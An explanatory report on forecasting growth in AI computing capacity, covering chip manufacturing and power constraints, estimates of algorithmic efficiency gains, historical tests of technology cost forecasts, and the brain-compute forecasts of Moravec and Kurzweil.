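The shortage begins in chip manufacturing. An AI chip consists of one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A process called advanced packaging joins them into one unit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory.

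To find out which of these steps limited production, Epoch AI used chip sales to estimate how much silicon, memory and packaging each type of chip needed. It compared these amounts with the world's supply, allowing for the weeks between each step and the finished chip. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies.

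When AI chip makers used only a small part of the world's packaging and memory, they could grow faster than the supply by taking a larger share. Now that they use over 90%, they can grow only about as fast as the supply, plus whatever designers gain by getting more computing out of each unit. Their use of logic dies could in principle still grow about eightfold if they took supply from phones and PCs.

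Packaging capacity has grown quickly, but growth has slowed. Epoch AI, using analysts' estimates, puts capacity at around 14,500 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. It grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew at a similar rate in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, although higher prices may explain some of that growth. If packaging keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, computing capacity can grow 2.5-fold only if designers get about 30% more computing out of each packaged wafer every year.

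In Epoch AI's view, memory was perhaps the tightest limit at the end of 2025. By May 2026 it made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The companies that make this memory also supply it for PCs and phones, so demand from AI data centres raised prices for everyone else.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in May that chip production had become a binding constraint. Its *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. This makes forecasts for the next year or two somewhat easier, because the factories that will supply the chips already exist or are under construction. It also means that a single event could disrupt the trend. Floods in Thailand interrupted the fall in hard-disk prices, and an earthquake or a war in Taiwan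 could do much more damage to the supply of AI chips.

Power limits growth in the longer term. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the chips sold so far would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. Data centres with 20 million H100-equivalents would therefore need around 25 gigawatts. Leading chips deliver about 40% more computing per watt each year, which compounds to 5.4 times as much after five years.

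If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2030, it will rise 98-fold and its power demand about 18-fold, to roughly 450 gigawatts. That is more than four times the average power in the IEA's central projection for all the world's data centres that year, and about an eighth of the world's electricity. At 3.3-fold growth, the chips would need about 1,800 gigawatts, half of the world's electricity. Growth in capacity will therefore have to slow well before 2030 unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far or power companies build far more than the IEA expects.

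## Software: how much computing a given task needs

If power and chip factories limit how fast capacity can grow, better software can still get more work out of the same chips, a gain that chip counts don't measure. Software can use more of a machine's capacity, as virtual machines did for lightly used servers, or reach the same result with fewer operations.

### From six hours to under half a second

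Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, showed how much computing power ordinary code can waste. They started with a four-line program that multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers) in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, and rewrote it in stages. The fastest version ran 62,806 times as fast as the first, equal to about 32 years of doubling every two years. In lecture slides, Hennessy (2020) rounds the speedups to 50-fold from switching to the language C, 7-fold from using all 18 processor cores, 20-fold from better use of memory and 9-fold from instructions that handle several numbers at once.

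Schardl (2023), a co-author of the 2020 paper, uses a similar experiment with smaller steps in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*. The table below combines his figures with those in course slides by FastCode. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
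| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimization turned on | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| All cores in parallel | 3.04 | 18 |
| Work split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions | 0.39 | 3.3 |

Every version does the same 137 billion multiplications and additions. Python is slow because it interprets each instruction while the program runs, whereas a compiler translates C into machine code beforehand. The order of the loops matters because a processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together. The original order ran down the columns of one matrix, so the processor used only one number from each fetch. Splitting the work into blocks lets the processor reuse numbers while they are still in the small, fast memory on the chip.

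According to Schardl's figures, the machine could in theory do about 836 billion operations per second. The Python version used less than 0.001% of that, and the last version used about 42%. Further tuning could therefore make the last version at most 2.4 times faster, so a gain as large as the one already made over the Python version can happen only once.

The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. Switching from Python to C made the program 47 times faster in the 2020 paper but only 18 times faster in the course version, probably because the course turned on compiler optimization later. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) reported an even larger gain from switching to C, but said the results exaggerate the difference because Python is so unsuited to this problem. Leiserson and colleagues expected software gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and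 sporadic", with diminishing returns, so forecasters have no steady rate to extrapolate.

Better algorithms, which need fewer steps, have also arrived at an uneven rate. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) counted 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s, when researchers also improved 34% of the families already known. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows.

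The gain from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the task. Sorting a list of $n$ items by comparing every pair takes about $n^2$ steps, while a better algorithm takes about $n \log_2 n$. The better algorithm needs about 1/100 as many steps for 1,000 items and about 1/50,000 as many for a million.

### Wirth's law

Most software is much less well tuned than the software in the last row of the table. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995) popularised the observation that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster". People now call this Wirth's law, though he credited it to his colleague Martin Reiser. Wirth presented it with some humour and thought it could be neither proved nor refuted.

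Wirth's examples suggest that software used up only part of the gain in hardware capacity. According to a passage quoted in jmoiron's *Wirth's Revenge*, a text editor needed 8,000 bytes in about 1970, and editors 25 years later needed 100 times as much. But for much of that time, the capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years, a rate that yields about a 10,000-fold increase in 20 years. Wirth also claimed that the larger programs were no faster, but a few remembered programs are weak evidence for that.

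His explanation, that customers accepted large programs because they had trouble telling essential features from pleasant extras, is more convincing than the law itself. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, reports a related argument by Leiserson and colleagues, that programmers chose convenient languages to save their own time. Someone whose new computer is twice as fast may therefore wait just as long for a document to open.

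### Holding the result fixed

AI researchers have tried to measure software progress as a trend. They choose a fixed result, such as a test score, and track how much training compute developers need to reach it. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. If developers need only a third as much compute a year later, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency also includes gains from better training data.

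In 2020 Hernandez and Brown applied this method to image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the chosen target. Software seems to have contributed little if the target is easy enough for early models to reach with somewhat more compute, but almost everything if the target is so hard that they might never reach it at any practical scale.

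The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It relates each model's performance to its size, training data and date, and attributes to software any improvement that size and amount of data don't explain. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.4.

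*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that economists measure productivity in much the same way. Both methods share a weakness, which here means that if the model is wrong about how much extra size and data help, the error ends up in the estimate of software progress.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Most later estimates are higher, and all are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts tests of different difficulty on one scale to compare models that were never given the same test. Its main method gives a 6-fold gain per year, with intervals that extend from 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. Two other methods in the paper give 10-fold and 20-fold gains per year.

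Ho reviewed these figures and their problems in Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and tests become too easy within a few years. His own model assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill and others objected to this assumption and estimated a 3-fold gain instead, with an interval of 2 to 40. Recalculating the 2024 estimate with newer data left it at 3 but widened its interval to between 1.5 and 64.

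Drawing a line through the most efficient models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

The highest serious estimates measure how fast the computing needed to match an existing result falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain in efficiency among models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

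Catching up is easier partly because a new model can learn from the outputs of an older one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 33-fold reduction does not count the compute used to train BERT itself. A company at the frontier has no better model to copy, so forecasts of how fast the best models will improve should not use catch-up rates.

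| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, updated interval | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 2–50 |
| Whitfill and others | 3 | 2–40 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16–60 | |
| Ho's personal guess, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) |

Ho still thinks "several times a year" is about right, because different methods support it. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used a similar amount of training compute but scores much better on a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a twofold to fivefold gain each year. But the methods use much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

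Summaries for policymakers differ just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly efficiency gain of 2 to 6 times, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times.

Prices can also be used to measure how efficiently models run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year. For openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, the fall is 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The paper treats this as consistent with the training estimates and pools the two.

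*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that such numbers measure different things. That seems right, since a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it needs less computing to run, which raises efficiency in use but lowers it in training.

### Where the gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold reduction. Even with estimates from other research for improvements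 they did not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

Comparing models of different sizes revealed the missing gains. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, process a whole passage at once. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target, and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale, much as a good sorting method's advantage grows with the length of the list.

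Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the training compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, and a 2022 correction to earlier advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data accounts for another 3.7-fold. All other improvements contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the gain the researchers could account for.

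This account is plausible, but the evidence comes from very small models. Epoch AI notes in its essay that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and the LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning. The two changes still explained most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25%, so the ranking of causes is more trustworthy than the figure of 352.

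Their experiments did not test better data, which may be the larger source of efficiency gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Combining the newest data with the newest methods cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate reductions would give.

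Their rate is well below 3, partly because small models don't show any gains that appear only at large scale. But Patel and Han suspect that better data may help small models more, because a small model has less capacity and needs carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from a bigger, messier collection. There is also a limit to how much selection can help, since most of their collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages.

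### Multiplying the growth rates

Forecasts usually multiply growth in hardware by growth in software efficiency to get growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing that older software would need for the same result. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for software efficiency, and rounds the product down to 10-fold growth a year. The table below combines the 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI chip sales since 2024 with different estimates of efficiency growth.

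| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5-fold | 3,100-fold |
| 3 | 7.5-fold | 24,000-fold |
| 6 | 15-fold | 760,000-fold |
| 50 | 125-fold | 31 billion-fold |

The two middle rows use the central efficiency estimates from 2024 and 2025, and after five years they differ by a factor of 32. Annual hardware growth factors of 2.3 and 3.3 lead to a difference of only a factor of 6 over the same period. The forecast therefore depends more on the efficiency estimate, which is based on weaker data. Forecasts of when AI will reach human level often depend on the product of hardware growth and efficiency growth.

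Multiplication also assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate whatever happened to hardware. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of a recent type of Transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold. Nobody has to invent anything for this to happen. If the advantage follows a power of training compute $C$, then

$$f(C) = kC^s, \qquad s = \frac{\ln 1.63}{\ln 4.1} \approx 0.35$$

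where $k$ is a constant. Effective compute is $C \times f(C)$, so it grows in proportion to $C^{1.35}$. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 3.4-fold, compared with 4.1-fold if the forecaster simply multiplied 2.5 by 1.63. If training compute stopped growing, this source of efficiency gains would stop too.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models shows a constant twofold advantage. An estimate that uses an old design as its baseline can therefore show rapid progress that a company already using Transformers will not get.

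*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that simple multiplication is wrong. That is too strong, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used such small models. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for such methods. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones, which is a good reason for caution about the result.

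Some evidence suggests that progress can continue without much more training compute. Ho notes that AI capabilities had kept improving over the previous year although training compute had grown little, and he thinks better data are the more likely explanation. If he is right, a shortage of power or chips would slow efficiency gains less than the LSTM comparison suggests, but nobody outside the AI companies has run large enough experiments to measure how much less.

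## How accurate trend forecasts have been in tests on past technologies

People remember Moore's 1965 forecast because it was strikingly accurate, and the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days because it was wildly wrong, so neither is good evidence of how accurate trend forecasts usually are. Researchers test this with hindcasts, in which they make forecasts from data up to a past date and compare them with what followed. J. Doyne Farmer, of the Santa Fe Institute and later the University of Oxford, co-wrote most of the studies described here, so they are not fully independent of one another.

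### Four curves through the same data

Nagy and colleagues (2011) rejected steady exponential growth in six long series by testing how well it fit the data, not by forecasting later values from earlier ones. Five of the series start in the nineteenth century, and each includes only technologies that set a new record.

The researchers also fitted three faster-growing curves. One joined two exponentials at a break. Another was Kurzweil's "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The third reached infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so such growth would have to end. All three fitted the historical data closely, but their forecasts for the next few decades differed widely. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two joined exponentials did better than the curve that reaches infinity in five of the six series, but the margins were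 too small to show which was the better model.

The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they end before growth in the combined speed of the TOP500 slowed in 2013. Extending the acceleration past 2013 would have produced a larger error than assuming constant growth.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested forecasts rather than only fitting curves. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from memory chips to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each forecasting rule to the data up to a given year, used it to forecast the cost in every later year with data, and then repeated this for other cutoff years.

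They compared six rules. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. It ties cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-w}$$

Here $c$ is the unit cost, $Q$ is cumulative production, $c_0$ and $Q_0$ are their starting values, and $w$ measures how strongly cost responds to production. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, finds a $w$ of 0.34, so each doubling of the total payload launched has cut the cost per kilogram by about 21%. The usual explanation is that companies learn by doing.

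Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. But the tests of Wright's law used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess, so its small lead might disappear in practice. A rule that combined both laws fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production of most technologies has also grown roughly exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls by 10% a year. Each doubling then comes with a 27% fall in cost, and both laws give the same forecast. If cumulative production slows to a doubling every six years, Wright's law predicts a 27% fall over those six years, and Moore's law predicts 47%. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with such a slowdown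 to tell which law is right. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

AI chips may eventually show which of the two laws forecasts better. If shortages of power or packaging slow production, Wright's law implies that performance per dollar will improve more slowly too, while Moore's law implies that it won't. The forecaster would still have to decide whether to count production of AI chips alone or of all chips made in similar factories. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, shows that such choices can change a forecast significantly even at the same learning rate.

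Errors grew with the length of the forecast under every rule. The 2013 study used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, with an expected error of about a factor of two by 2020 and five by 2030. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a formula for the expected size of forecast errors. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock whose effect is permanent.

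A random walk and an ordinary trend line give different forecasts after an event such as the 2011 floods in Thailand, which raised hard-disk prices. A trend line would have predicted that prices would return to their old path, and a random walk that they would resume falling from their new, higher level. Prices stayed comparatively flat for several years, so both forecasts would have been too low, but the random walk would have been closer.

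The forecast starts from the latest cost and repeats the average yearly change over the last $m$ years. It can go wrong in two ways. First, new shocks accumulate. If $K$ is the yearly volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, then $\tau$ years of shocks add $K^2\tau$ to the variance of the log error. Second, the average yearly change is only an estimate, with a variance of $K^2/m$. The forecast repeats the error in that estimate every year for $\tau$ years, which adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together these give

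$$\text{variance of the log error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers the same length of time as the historical record. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend itself is the larger term.

Volatility is high for computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond estimate $K$ at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, compared with 0.1 or less for most chemicals. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. For an illustrative $K$ of 0.3 and a five-year forecast from three yearly changes, the 95% range extends above and below the central forecast by a factor of

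$$e^{1.96 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{5 + 25/3}} \approx 8.6$$

Transistor costs have fallen by about 39% a year, or 12-fold over five years. With 20 yearly changes to extrapolate from, a forecast that this trend will continue could be off by a factor of 4.4 either way. The cost will very probably keep falling, but the actual fall over five years could be anywhere from 2.8-fold to 53-fold.

These figures assume that the drift is constant, that the shocks are independent and normally distributed, and that the forecaster knows $K$. In practice the forecaster has to estimate $K$ from the same data. Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal, allows for this. Using it raises the factor only from 4.4 to 4.8 when there are 20 yearly changes, but from 8.6 to more than 100 when there are three.

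To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Each used five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They divided every error by the technology's estimated volatility to combine the results. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

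Adding this correlation to the model made the predicted errors match the actual ones. The match in size is limited evidence for the model, because Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to produce it. When they estimated the correlation directly from the cost data, they got a much lower value, which their test rejected. The match across 20 horizons is better evidence, since a single adjustment could easily have failed to fit them all. With the stronger correlation and a known $K$ of 0.3, the factors of 8.6 and 4.4 become about 14 and 7.

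Longer records also improved forecasts about as much as expected. Errors fell steadily as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of yearly changes from 4 to 16. Older data usually helped, so an analyst who discards the early part of a series needs a good reason to think the trend changed.

### What this means for the earlier forecasts

Moore's 1965 forecast used about five years of data to look ten years ahead, so uncertainty about the trend accounted for two-thirds of the forecast's variance. At a volatility of 0.3, the 95% range would have run from one twenty-fifth of his forecast to 25 times it. His forecast was off by only a factor of two, partly because he had an engineering argument as well as a chart, and perhaps partly through luck.

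AI chip sales since 2024 provide less than three years of data, so a five-year projection is roughly comparable to the first worked example. Quarterly data give a better estimate of volatility, but they don't make the average growth rate more certain, because it depends only on the first and last points. With 12 quarterly changes instead of three yearly ones, the range shrinks from a factor of more than 100 to about 11, but more frequent measurements over the same three years can't bring it below 8.6. At the same volatility, the 90% range for the yearly growth rate extends by a third either way, just enough to cover Epoch AI's revision from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold.

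The inventory by Hilbert and López covers 21 years, and extending it to 2025 requires a forecast 18 years ahead. At a volatility of 0.3, the 95% range for that forecast runs from one-thirtieth of the predicted value to 30 times it. Their forecast seemed to come within a factor of 1.7 of the outcome, but a match that close would be due in good part to luck, even if the two totals counted the same machines.

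### A cost with one falling part

The newest test covers solar and wind power. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) divides the cost of each project into the main equipment (the solar panels or the wind turbine) and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of wind projects have not fallen.

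When parts of a total cost fall at different rates, the total falls more slowly over time, even if each part keeps to its own trend. Suppose two parts start equal, and one falls by 4% a year while the other stays constant. The total at first falls by 2% a year, but after 20 years by only about 1.2%, because the constant part by then makes up more of it. On this basis, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a minimum cost of about $35 per megawatt-hour and solar to fall to about $8 by 2050. Extrapolating only the total cost of wind would miss the minimum. The decline in the cost of AI computing could slow in the same way if chips keep getting cheaper but electricity and buildings do not.

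They tested the part of their model that forecasts how much each country's costs, excluding panels or turbines, differ from the world average. They fitted it to five-year periods and compared its forecasts with later data. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They did not test the worldwide part this way because, with only two short data series, the result would have been meaningless. They report that actual renewable costs have so far typically stayed within the 95% ranges from the Farmer and Lafond method, which is encouraging, though the ranges are wide.

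It is still unclear whether Wright's law or Moore's law gives better forecasts. If solar construction slows, as it eventually must, Wright's law gives a 2050 cost of $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour instead of $8. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider that gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

### What the tests leave out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They used the full record to decide which to drop, including years that a forecaster in the past could not have seen. Technologies that failed early are also missing, because they rarely leave long price series. The results therefore apply best to technologies already known to have kept improving. Only 4 of the remaining 53 are in the hardware group, and most of the others are chemicals.

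The tests also cover costs, but many of the earlier forecasts were of numbers of machines or users. A cost can keep halving for a long time, while the number of phones has a limit that early data cannot show. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production follows an exponential trend less closely than cost does. As an illustration, they extended solar energy's past growth of 42.5% a year and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. At 30% a year, the rate Baumgärtner and Farmer now assume for solar deployment, it would supply about 5% by then. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* also describes the spread of small technologies such as heat pumps as particularly hard to project, especially early on and from short records.

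The other main gap in the model is that it doesn't represent sudden breaks, though the data contain several and they contribute to the measured errors. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. That holds for an average over many technologies, so a break could still ruin the forecast for a single one. Farmer and Lafond also found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years.

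The TOP500 is an example of such a break. A forecaster in June 2013 had 20 years of data, but by November 2026 the combined speed was one-fortieth of what the old trend implied. With a volatility of 0.3, the simple formula gives a 95% range of a factor of 16, which the outcome fell well outside. Allowing for correlated shocks widens the range to a factor of about 42, which just includes the outcome. If the true volatility was lower than 0.3, this range would also have been too narrow.

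### Models compared with experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested expert forecasts and forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts covered six energy technologies and came from various past years. The models' ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer to it.

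Part of the models' advantage may come from giving wider ranges, which catch more outcomes. In the same study's forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence. But wider ranges don't explain why the models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual outcomes.

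Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, probably because government policies and market changes sped it up. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error at long horizons, so a forecaster can't correct for this one with a standard adjustment. The test covers only one industry during an unusual period, and experts may do better elsewhere.

Expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. In computing, IDC's 2012 forecast of PC shipments was less accurate than assuming no growth. Both cases fit Farmer and Lafond's concern that shared information, herding and vested interests can bias experts.

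Experts seem more useful when they judge how a technology works and a model forecasts its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and others in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project must customise them. The researchers convert these ratings into learning rates using data on other technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

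Moore's 1975 forecast shows why knowledge of a technology matters in forecasting its progress. A random walk fitted to the previous 16 years would have predicted that components per chip would keep doubling every year, but Moore knew enough about chip design to expect the slowdown.

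## From computing trends to forecasts of machine intelligence

Forecasting when machines will match human intelligence takes both a hardware trend and an estimate of how much computing power intelligence requires. Nobody knows how to measure that amount directly, so most forecasters have started with an estimate for the human brain and used the hardware trend to project when computers would match it. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra did this in 1998, 2005 and 2020 respectively, and parts of their forecasts can now be checked.

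### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and knew what such programs cost to run. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

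$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the whole brain at $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

The estimate depends heavily on scaling by volume. By the paper's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would have given $10^{12}$. Moravec preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. He also pointed to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the computing he attributed to a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but this is a weak check because he had no separate measurement of that fraction.

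Moravec expected $1,000 to buy the necessary hardware in the 2020s, with computers doubling in performance every 12 months. His *Rise of the Robots* mentions a $1,600 Apple laptop that ran 500 million instructions per second. Reaching $10^{14}$ instructions per second for $1,000 would take about 18 doublings in performance per dollar. Counting from 1999, when the laptop went on sale, that would happen in 2017 with a doubling every year, 2027 with one every 18 months and 2036 with one every two years.

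The hardware forecast has held up well. In 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip delivered about $10^{14}$ operations per second for roughly $10,000, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. At 2025 prices, $1,000 bought about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ 8-bit operations per second on Nvidia's B300. That price covers only the chip, and treating an 8-bit operation as equal to one of Moravec's instructions is generous.

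*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's forecasts changed. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose from $10^{12}$ in the early 1970s to $10^{13}$ in the mid-1980s and then $10^{14}$. His predicted date also moved, largely because he changed his mind about who would pay for the machine. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build it in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a supercomputer in 20 years, and by the mid-1980s for a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030. The last tenfold rise in his brain estimate hardly changed the date, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

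Moravec also argued that AI progresses at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. At a million instructions per second, programs could track a white line, and at 100 million they could follow a road. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if the speed of researchers' computers drives progress, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. AI companies have since done something close to giving a few researchers supercomputers, and the results favour Moravec. But even Moravec expected machine intelligence to lag behind the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines with $10^{14}$ instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, some 25 years after his date for the hardware.

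### Kurzweil's thousand dollars

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* gives two dates. By 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2045 would come the singularity, his term for technical progress too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument for 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy $10^{17}$ calculations per second, and the world would spend $10^{12}$ dollars a year on computing. The capacity added each year would then be

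$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^3} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26} \text{ calculations per second}$$

which is also his figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy $10^{26}$, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

Kurzweil's price forecasts have been far too optimistic. In a timetable in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, $1,000 buys $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2020. Carlsmith's figures for the V100 imply about $10^{13}$ for the same price, a thousand times less. In 2025, the B300 still fell short by a factor of about 85. If AI chips keep doubling in performance per dollar every 1.7 years, they will reach the level forecast for 2020 in about 2036.

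The mid-2040s figure requires much faster growth. Going from $10^{17}$ to $10^{26}$ takes 30 doublings. Kurzweil allowed about 13 years for them, or one every five months, but at the recent rate they would take 51 years.

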